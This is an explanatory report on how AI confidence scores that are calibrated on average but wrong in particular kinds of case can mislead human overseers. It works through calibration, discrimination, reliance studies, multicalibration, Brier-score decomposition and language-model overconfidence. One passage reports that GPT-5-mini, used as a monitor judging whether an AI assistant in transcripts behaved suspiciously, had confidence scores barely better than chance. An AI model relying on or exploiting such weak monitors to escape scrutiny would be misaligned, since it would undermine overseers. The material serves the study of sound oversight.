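# How AI confidence that is accurate on average but wrong in particular kinds of case misleads human overseers

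## Confidence displays and what human overseers do with them

Many AI systems show their confidence that each output is right, as a percentage, a coloured badge or a phrase such as "probably". An overseer is the person who accepts, checks, corrects or rejects the outputs. Overseers usually have too many outputs to check in full, so they use the displayed confidence to decide which ones to check.

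Suppose a reviewer at a software company decides which of a chatbot's draft answers to check before they go to customers. One day 200 drafts are marked "90% confident", and the reviewer passes them all without checking. Of these, 180 are right, so the mark is accurate on average. But 98 of the 100 drafts about ordinary billing are right, compared with 82 of the 100 about cross-border tax. Customers with tax questions therefore receive 18 of the 20 wrong answers, and nothing on the reviewer's screen distinguishes their drafts from the others.

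An AI's confidence can match its accuracy overall and still be too high on some kinds of case and too low on others. Does that harm oversight more than confidence that is off by a similar amount everywhere?

### Where the displayed confidence comes from

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and its confidence is usually a class probability. The network computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The largest number is the confidence in the chosen class. This calculation does not ensure that the confidence equals the chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small, old image classifier with a 110-layer network on the same pictures. The old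 network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call this the only confidence signal that a language model has by construction. Developers still have to choose how to display it. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so they often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71, and either could appear on a screen as "confidence". Both measure the probability of one particular wording,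 so if a true answer can be worded in five ways, its probability is spread over all five.

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities. A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a prompt for an integer from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct", with 70 meaning moderately confident and no other output allowed. The model generates this number as it generates any other text, and the number may not match the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either signal can be well calibrated while the other is not. Models also convey confidence in words, by hedging or declining to answer.

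Labelling answers by confidence adds a cut-off. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) built an interface in which a language model split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Answers at 0.8 or above got a green badge, and participants could leave them alone. Lower ones, about a fifth of the subtasks, appeared in orange and required a person's input. An answer at 0.81 therefore looked the same as one at 0.99 but quite different from one at 0.79.

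### How people read a confidence display

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users and showed them several designs, including an answer marked "85%". Some thought the percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. This last interpretation is the worrying one for oversight, because she mistook a prediction that the answer was right for a report that it had been checked.

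Eight interviews can show that such readings exist but not how common they are. The same team then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers with percentages, labels, sources or no indicator. Confidence and source indicators slightly changed how accurate participants thought the answers were and how much they trusted them, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. These were ratings, though, and people's ratings of an answer may not match how they act on it.

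Showing uncertainty in finer detail does not necessarily help people check an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on single tokens, on relations within the answer and on the output as a whole. Token-level marks made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. With relation-level marks, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently relying on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

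People new to a system tend to take its confidence score roughly at face value, as the chance that it is right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw the AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the verdict was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence could help. A statistical model fitted to the participants' choices indicated that they started out expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, and that they initially estimated the AI's accuracy at about 65% when the display read 50%, somewhat above face value.

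### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if, at each confidence level, the share of outputs that are right equals that level. For example, of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, Pr(right | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. The definition applies to groups of outputs and doesn't specify which outputs in a group are wrong.

To test a score, an evaluator groups outputs by confidence and counts how many in each group were right. Here is an invented set of 200:

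| Confidence shown | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 (too high) |
| 0.75 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 (too low) |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence. The points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. The first row of the table would fall below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the last row would fall above it, which indicates underconfidence.

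Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the size of each gap, ignores its direction, and weights it by the group's share of the outputs:

ECE = (100/200 × 0.15) + (60/200 × 0) + (40/200 × 0.10) = 0.075 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.095

So confidence and accuracy differ by 9.5 percentage points on average. A cruder comparison of mean confidence (0.81) with overall accuracy (0.755) would give only 5.5 points, because the underconfidence in the last row offsets part of the overconfidence in the first. ECE prevents errors from cancelling between rows, but not within a row. The reviewer's 200 drafts all sit in one row, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.90, so they add nothing to the ECE even though 18 of the 100 tax drafts were wrong.

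The value also depends on how the evaluator groups the scores, since real scores rarely fall on just three numbers. Overseers seldom have even this value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, and a calibrated score can have none. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its score is no help in finding the errors.

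Two confidence scores can both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but differ in how much they help an overseer find errors. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A flat score gives every answer 0.6. A split score gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. If an overseer has time to check 50 answers, the flat score leaves them to pick at random, and they will find 20 of the 40 errors on average. With the split score, they can check the 50 answers scored 0.3 and find 35 errors.

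The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The flat score has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the split score has 0.81, where 1 would be perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. Scores that are all ten points too high can therefore still rank answers well, and subtracting ten points corrects them.

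Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for language models on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 answered 25% of questions wrongly. Dropping enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also removed 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. They were concerned with models that decline to answer, but an overseer who accepts only answers above a confidence cut-off faces the same trade-off.

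Xu and colleagues found something close to the flat score when they had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judge whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model was right on 76.8% of 306 transcripts, and refitting its confidence to observed accuracy lowered the ECE to about 0.05. But none of the 39 ways of computing confidence they tried had an AUROC above 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison between methods is weak, because many of them use repeated answers and only 30 of the transcripts had those. Recalibration cannot fix a score like this, because the score contains almost no information about which judgements are wrong.

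The same two measures apply to people's confidence in an AI's answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared this confidence with the models' own confidence for three language models. People's confidence was generally worse calibrated than the models', and it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Both gaps narrowed when the experimenters matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence.

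### Reliance

An overseer's decision to accept or reject an output can meet a right answer or a wrong one:

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measure these outcomes and warn against reading too much into agreement with an accurate system. The reviewer who passed all 200 drafts made 180 appropriate decisions without judging any of them.

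The meaning of "appropriate" is also disputed. The table grades each decision by how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that this makes the grade depend on luck, and proposes grading the strategy instead, so that deferring is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, would get 85% of each kind of question right. Deferring is then a good policy on billing, where the AI gets 98% right, even though it leads to the two errors, but a bad policy on tax, where the AI gets 82% right. A reviewer who takes "90%" at face value will defer on both because 90% is higher than 85%, which is correct reasoning from a misleading number.

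The confidence an AI displays affects whether people follow its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) surveys research in which people adopt high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, and are more likely to follow a confident AI when they are unsure themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The definition in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) includes following the recommendation despite contradictory information.

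### The two study designs

Most experiments on reliance study what *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls assistance, in which a person sees the AI's output and makes the decision. The alternatives are to merge human and AI predictions by a rule or to assign each case to one or the other. In the sequential design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, participants answer alone, then see the advice and may revise their answer. In the concurrent design, they see the advice with the problem. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies that used the sequential design and 4 that used the concurrent one; some used both. All but two of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers, so they provide weaker evidence about trained reviewers.

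Most studies use the sequential design because it lets researchers distinguish reliance from agreement that would have happened anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own answer. Suppose a participant and an AI initially agree on 80 of 100 cases, and the participant switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the other 20. Final agreement is 95%, but reliance is 75%.

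Recording people's first answers also makes other measures possible. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it on a numerical scale. Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way. Neither measure shows whether people were right to move. About half of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis address this by tracking how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

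Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer makes the task less realistic. People who review finished drafts do not normally write their own answer first, and doing so may change how they treat the AI's answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that anchoring, in which the first answer seen pulls later judgement towards it, is reported more often when the AI's recommendation comes first. It is less clear whether answering first improves final accuracy, because Steyvers and Kumar found studies for and against.

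Kokje and colleagues tested a design related to the sequential one, in which people see the AI's advice only if they ask for it. Eighty participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants asked for advice in about 27% of the trials where they had the choice, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always visible. They did better with always-visible advice when the AI was right, and slightly better with advice on request when it was wrong. However, the AI was wrong on only 12 of the 160 pairs, too few to tell whether the latter difference was real.

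## Wrong everywhere or wrong only in some kinds of case

The reviewer's "90% confident" mark was too low for billing questions and too high for tax questions, and the two errors cancelled out. Comparing this fault with confidence that is too high everywhere requires working out what decisions each kind of score allows, which can be done exactly in simple cases.

### The local error

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, define the error of a confidence score at an input *x* as

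δ(*x*) = P(right | *x*) − confidence(*x*)

Confidence is too high for inputs like *x* when δ is negative and too low when δ is positive. For the reviewer's drafts, δ is +0.08 on billing and −0.08 on tax. A reliability diagram plots only the average of δ over all cases with the same score, which is zero for the drafts marked 90%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built an artificial data set of 10,000 points in three clusters to show that average accuracy can hide large errors. In one cluster the true odds were about 2.7 times what the displayed confidence implied, in another they were lower by the same factor, and in the third they matched. A displayed confidence of 50% therefore meant a true chance of 73%, 27% or 50%, depending on the cluster. The reliability diagram for the whole set looked nearly calibrated, but separate diagrams for the clusters showed the errors.

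The value of δ depends on how fully *x* describes the case. If *x* describes the question and the model's answer completely, P(right | *x*) is 0 or 1, because the answer is either right or wrong. Any confidence between 0% and 100% is then off. The useful quantity for oversight is δ averaged over a kind of case that someone could describe in advance, such as tax questions, because someone could measure the model's accuracy on those cases. A regime is a kind of case in which this average is consistently above or below zero.

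### Multicalibration

Nalisnick and colleagues treat every form of calibration as relative to how the inputs are grouped. If all inputs are in one group, a calibrated model only has to predict the overall rate, but if each input is its own group, the model has to predict the true probability for each one. Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the score the model gives them, so it allows any mixture of errors among inputs with the same score as long as the errors average out.

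Multicalibration asks for more. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed it as a standard of fairness for predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay. The evaluator first names a collection of groups. A score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group *S* in the collection and every score *v*,

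|P(right | *x* in *S*, confidence = *v*) − *v*| ≤ α

The full definition exempts a small share of each group, because some scores occur too rarely to test. The reviewer's 90% mark doesn't meet the definition for the groups "billing" and "tax" unless α is at least 0.08. Showing 98% on billing and 82% on tax would meet it with α = 0. Groups may overlap, so the score for a long question about German tax has to be accurate for long questions, for German ones and for tax ones.

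No score can be calibrated on every conceivable group, because that would require perfect prediction, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note is unattainable from a limited sample. In their example, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten winter days in one city, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly wrong for the group made up of the two dry days, but nobody could have picked those days out beforehand. The groups must therefore be recognisable from what is known about a case when the prediction is made. The reviewer's tax drafts can be recognised as a group at that point, but the 18 wrong drafts among them can't.

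Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee calibration for subgroups that weren't named. A lender could score every member of a poor community at the community's average repayment rate. These scores would be calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for the members who are likely to repay. Similarly, showing 82% confidence on all tax questions could hide a difference in accuracy between questions about income tax and customs duty.

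### How it differs from other faults in a score

Under uniform miscalibration, the error depends only on the score. If answers shown at 90% are right 80% of the time whatever their topic, relabelling 90% as 80% fixes all of them. Errors that vary from score to score can also be fixed, because an evaluator can read the correction for each score off a reliability diagram. Relabelling even works when regimes have errors in opposite directions, provided they get different scores, but it fails when they share a score. If the billing drafts had carried 95% and the tax drafts 90%, the diagram would have shown accuracies of 98% and 82%, and two new labels would have fixed both.

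Confidence can discriminate weakly even when there are no regimes. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a flat score of 60% is the best possible, and δ is 0 throughout. If the model is instead right on 90% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other, the same flat score has a δ of +0.3 in one half and −0.3 in the other, and a better score could tell the halves apart. Either situation could have produced the near-chance discrimination that Xu and colleagues found in GPT-5-mini's confidence.

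High accuracy doesn't rule out confidence that is wrong in particular kinds of case either. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) construct a classifier that gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.7. It is calibrated at both, and it always predicts the more likely class, so no classifier could be more accurate on the same inputs. Yet its scores differ from the true probabilities for every input.

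Distribution shift is a change in the inputs between when a score is tested and when it is used. Regimes exist without any shift, but a shift can expose them. If tax questions rise from half of the reviewer's drafts to three quarters, the accuracy of drafts marked 90% falls to 86%, even though the model is as good at each topic as before. A score calibrated within each topic would stay calibrated under any mix of the two. When Perez-Lebel and his co-authors tested pretrained vision and language networks, they found that cases with equal scores differed in accuracy, notably under distribution shift.

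### Errors that cancel are missing information

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers of two kinds. It is right on 95% of 700 easier ones and on 70% of 300 harder ones, which makes 875 right answers in all. Compare two displays:

- Display U, for "uniform", shows 99% on the easier answers and 90% on the harder ones.
- Display R, for "regime-dependent", shows 87.5% on every answer.

U is 4 points too high on the easier answers and 20 points too high on the harder ones, so its ECE is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 points. Relabelling its 99% as 95% and its 90% as 70% removes both errors. R is 7.5 points too low on the easier answers and 17.5 points too high on the harder ones. These errors cancel, so its ECE is 0.

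The Brier score is a measure that registers both faults. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy at that score, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each score and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.1094, and it is the same for every display of the same answers. Zhu and Ebert, two forecast researchers, describe reliability as how far people can take the stated probabilities at face value. They add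 that a statistical correction can always improve reliability but never resolution.

The sum is 0.0131 − 0.0131 + 0.1094 for U and 0 − 0 + 0.1094 for R, so both displays have a Brier score of 0.1094 to four decimal places. This makes them a fair test of errors of similar size. U separates the two kinds of answer but loses the benefit because its labels are misleading, while R's accurate labels don't separate them.

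Murphy's terms don't show whether R could have separated the answers. A later split does, and it follows from a fact about any set of numbers, that their average square equals the square of their average plus their variance. Applied to the local errors at a given score, this means

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Averaged over all scores, the first term on the right is the calibration loss, which Murphy called reliability, and the variance term is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different chances of being right. Errors that cancel out add nothing to the calibration loss, so they count only toward the grouping loss. In a cancer example from *Beyond calibration*, 60% of the patients with a risk score of 0.6 have cancer, but the proportion is 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. The score is calibrated overall but is 40 percentage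 points away from the actual cancer rate in each subgroup.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, proves this split of the Brier score. He credits the term "grouping loss" to Kull and Flach and suggests "information gap loss" as another name. He also notes that Murphy and Winkler had seen by 1977 that a score could be calibrated at every level and still miss the true probabilities. In the form given by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, the remaining part of the Brier score is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty that would remain if the display showed the true probability for each kind of case:

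| Display | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.0131 | 0 | 0.0963 | 0.1094 |
| R | 0 | 0.0131 | 0.0963 | 0.1094 |

How much of the loss is irreducible depends on how the cases are described. If someone found a way to divide the harder answers into better and worse ones, some of the 0.0963 would become grouping loss. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses "refinement loss" for the grouping and irreducible losses combined.

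Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that when predictions are measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the grouping loss equals the information about the outcome that the input contains and the score leaves out. For R, the overall uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.54 bits, and learning the answer's kind would remove 0.08 bits. Recalibration cannot supply this information because it uses only the score and must turn equal scores into equal scores, so R would still give both kinds of answer the same score.

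### What calibration on average guarantees

A score calibrated on average supports good decisions when the loss from each action depends only on whether the answer is right. An overseer who treats each calibrated score *s* as the chance of being right then computes the true average loss from every action at that score. Choosing the action with the lowest average loss at each score gives the lowest total loss of any rule based on the score alone.

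That sentence is both the result and its proof, and Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the formal version. It follows that the overseer never does worse on average than by ignoring the score, because ignoring it is also a rule based on the score alone. The overseer's estimate of the total cost will also be right on average, which Simeone calls predictability.

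*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) stresses that the guarantee holds only on average. The guarantee also compares only decision rules that use the same score. A different score might allow much better decisions, because a score can be calibrated without separating cases that have different outcomes. The guarantee also assumes that the overseer has no other information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that the guarantee can fail when overseers combine the score with their own confidence.

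When confidence scores are miscalibrated, an overseer can still make the best decisions possible from the scores alone by replacing each score with the actual accuracy at that score and then applying the usual cut-off. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, moving the cut-off works equally well. They note that moving the cut-off can't correct scores that are calibrated overall but overconfident or underconfident in particular subgroups.

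### What the two displays cost

Suppose a missed error means a loss of 10, and a check means a loss of 1.5 but catches any error. Accepting an answer that has a chance *p* of being right means an average loss of 10 × (1 − *p*). This is more than 1.5 when *p* is below 0.85, so an overseer should check answers with less than an 85% chance of being right.

An overseer who trusts either display accepts every answer, since 99%, 90% and 87.5% are all above 85%. The overseer then misses all 125 errors, at a cost of 1,250. The best policy is to check the 300 harder answers and accept the rest. The checks cost 450 and the 35 errors among the easier answers cost 350, for a total of 800.

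An overseer with display U can find this policy by recording outcomes. The answers shown at 90% are right only 70% of the time, so the overseer starts checking them, and the cost falls to 800. Display R shows 87.5% for every answer, and 87.5% of the answers are right, so the score looks accurate however many outcomes the overseer records. Checking everything would cost 1,500, so the overseer can't get the cost below 1,250 using R's score alone.

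An overseer who takes U's scores at face value expects 37 errors, 7 among the easier answers and 30 among the harder ones, but gets 125. With R, the overseer expects 125 errors and gets 125. The large gap under U is a reason to distrust its scores, but an overseer with R gets no such warning. Whether people respond to the gap by mentally correcting the scores is a question for experiments on outcome feedback.

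However, U can be worse than R if the overseer takes its scores at face value. Suppose the model is right on only 90% of the easier answers and still on 70% of the harder ones. Overall accuracy is then 84%, so R shows 84% on every answer. That is just under the cut-off, so the overseer checks them all, at a cost of 1,500. If U shows 95% on the easier answers and 88% on the harder ones, the overseer accepts them all, and the 160 errors cost 1,600. An overseer who has learned what U's scores mean would check only the harder answers, at a total cost of 1,150.

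| Accuracy on easier and harder answers | Display | Scores shown | Cost at face value | Lowest cost using the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 70% | U | 99% and 90% | 1,250 | 800 |
| 95% and 70% | R | 87.5% | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 90% and 70% | U | 95% and 88% | 1,600 | 1,150 |
| 90% and 70% | R | 84% | 1,500 | 1,500 |

R always leads to the better of the two blanket policies, accepting everything or checking everything. U can lead to the worse one, as in the third row. But once an overseer has learned what U's scores mean, U is at least as good as R whatever the particular numbers, because its separate score for each kind of answer lets the overseer copy any policy that is possible with R and often improve on it.

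R is an extreme case because it has only one score. An ordinary display has many, and hidden regimes may be present at some scores and not others, but the same arithmetic applies at each score. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues derive limits on the avoidable cost hidden regimes can cause, using the accuracy at a score, the grouping loss there and the cut-off. For R in the first example, their formulas put the avoidable cost between 100 and 461, and the actual figure is 450 (1,250 minus 800). The danger is greatest when the accuracy at a score is close to the cut-off, because even small differences between cases then put some of them on the wrong side.

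The same team tested six pretrained models on 14 hate speech detection data sets, with a range of costs for false positives and false negatives. ECE was a very poor guide to how much recalibration would improve decisions. An estimate that counted only errors large enough to change a decision tracked the improvement closely (r² = 0.88). Two displays with the same average error can therefore do very different amounts of harm, whether they are wrong everywhere or only in some kinds of case.

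### The argument that regime-dependent error is worse

The case for regarding regime-dependent miscalibration as the greater danger to oversight rests on four premises.

1. Overseers take scores at face value. The participants in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment started out roughly this way. The strongest objection is that calibration often makes no difference to how well people use a score. Of two user studies that Nalisnick and colleagues cite, one found that people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed, and the other found that confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. The premise also doesn't favour either display by itself, since U and R both cost 1,250 at face value in the first example. The argument needs overseers who begin at face value and would change their reading if the outcomes contradicted it.

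2. Average audits reassure them. An audit that reported only ECE would flag U, at 8.8 points, and pass R, at 0. But an audit can reassure only people who see one, and the public model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contained none. The premise is more plausible for hospitals or companies that test a system themselves before they adopt it.

3. Feedback sorted by score cannot expose the fault. For regimes that cancel at every score, this is true by arithmetic. The objection is that overseers see the answers as well as the scores, so they can sort the outcomes in other ways. The reviewer could have tallied one day's drafts by topic and found 18 errors on tax against 2 on billing. This works only if the regimes follow a division that someone thinks of trying. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that for text and images they need not match any label or obvious category, which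 is why they and others have developed methods to search for them.

4. The bad regime is where errors cost most or where people check worst. If errors cost more in some kinds of case, the guarantee for calibrated scores no longer holds, because it assumes that a missed error costs the same everywhere. But nothing in the definition of a regime puts the overconfidence where the stakes are high, and very high stakes can even protect an overseer. In the first example, checking the harder answers is worthwhile once a missed error among them costs more than 5. An overseer who knows the stakes and reads R's 87.5% at face value will check them once it costs more than 12, so R misleads only between those two figures. Poor checking also makes accurate confidence less valuable. If checks caught only 60% of the errors among the harder answers, checking them would save 90 instead of 450, and if checks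 caught half or fewer, it would save nothing.

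## Where language models misjudge their own reliability

Regimes matter in practice only if real models have them and give the same confidence score to cases they handle well and cases they handle badly. Task difficulty is a natural place to look for regimes, because an evaluator can vary it on purpose.

### Hard and easy questions

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Across six sets of questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. This average overconfidence of 9 points combines large errors in both directions.

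The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any estimate. With a margin of 1 year, the hardest version, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

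Setting difficulty from the tables avoids selection bias. If an evaluator calls questions "hard" because a model got them wrong, some will be in that group only by chance, and the model will look overconfident on them.

The pattern also appears between ordinary exams. This table compares logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test:

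| Model | LSAT logic: confidence | LSAT logic: accuracy | SAT reading: confidence | SAT reading: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90% | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 83% | 99% |
| GPT-o3 | 82% | 97% | 76% | 98% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the exam where it did far worse. GPT-o3 did well on both exams and was underconfident on both, so a rule such as "distrust it on logic puzzles" may not hold from one model to another. The LSAT figures come from only 86 questions, but a 50-point gap is much too large to be chance.

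The effect arises because confidence responds less than accuracy to difficulty. Between the hardest and easiest versions of LifeEval, the actual probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46. A straight line through those two results gives

confidence = 28.8 + 0.56 × accuracy

with both in percent. The two are equal at about 66%. Below that point confidence is too high, and above it confidence is too low.

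Michael and colleagues favour an explanation from psychology, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A model that cannot fully tell hard questions from easy ones reports middling confidence on both. The explanation doesn't require models to be overconfident in general. The reviewer's 90% mark followed the same pattern, since it was accurate on average but too high for tax, the harder topic. In LifeEval, however, the question includes the margin, so the models had the information but didn't use it enough.

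Adjusting the confidence scores alone would fix much of the error in LifeEval, because hard questions mostly got lower scores than easy ones. An overseer could learn to read 34% as about 10% and 80% as about 92%. This would do little for GPT-4o's exam answers, because confidence was higher on the harder exam.

Overconfidence increased less in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the best achievable probability on LifeEval fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by an average of 1.7 points in the five reasoning models and 7.3 points in the other six. Memorized data may explain part of this difference. An automated check found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn on the actual life tables in about 71% of their answers. But the check almost never found such signs in the two Claude reasoning models, and their overconfidence rose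 by only 1.8 and 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4o.

### Finding regimes that nobody has named

An overseer could check results by exam or by difficulty, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wanted to find regimes that don't match any label. Their method estimates δ(*x*), the local error of the confidence score, from a set of inputs, the model's confidence on each one and a record of whether each answer was right.

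The method starts from residuals. A residual is 1 minus the confidence if the answer was right, and 0 minus the confidence if it was wrong. For a draft marked 90%, the residual is +0.1 if the draft is right and −0.9 if it is wrong. We can learn very little from a single residual, because even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong. But the average residual over the reviewer's 100 tax drafts is −0.08, which is the local error on tax.

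Averaging over similar cases requires a way to decide which cases are similar. A small neural network takes the language model's internal activations at the end of the prompt and turns them into 128 numbers, which serve as the input's position on a map. The estimate at *x* is then a weighted average of the residuals around it, known as a kernel average:

δ̂(*x*) = Σ *wᵢrᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*² / σ²)

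Here *rᵢ* is the residual of training case *i*, *dᵢ* is its distance from *x* on the map, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall. A case at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

The network learns its map by making the average of δ̂² as large as possible. That average is 0 if the map mixes the reviewer's tax and billing drafts together, because their residuals cancel, and 0.0064 if it separates them, because every estimate is then +0.08 or −0.08. A map that placed every draft far from all the others would raise the average to 0.09, because each estimate would equal the draft's own residual, but it would only record which drafts happened to be right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty against isolated points, which applies whenever the weights around a case add up to less than 20. They choose the remaining settings by checking whether adding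 δ̂ to the confidence lowers the Brier score on cases kept out of training.

The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters. The method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, although it was never given the cluster each point belonged to. In further artificial tests, where the error varied smoothly across the inputs, the estimates got worse mainly when the errors were small and changed direction over short distances.

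They then applied it to 12 base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral-3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Three of the four data sets were multiple-choice exams. MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, and MedMCQA covers medicine. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the model predicts which reply a person preferred.

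Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a method on 48 pairings of a model with a data set. In each pairing, the method identified one region of test cases where it estimated that confidence was more than 5 points too high, and another where it estimated that confidence was more than 5 points too low. Using a smoothed version of expected calibration error, they compared the worse of these two regions with the whole test set. The error was at least 0.06 higher in the worse region in 18 of the 48 pairings.

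They report that the worst region held 41% of the test cases on average in those 18 pairings. However, the sizes they list for individual pairings average only about 26% and range from under 1% to 48%. Even so, only three of the 18 regions held less than a tenth of the test cases, so most of them were not just a few rare, unusual cases.

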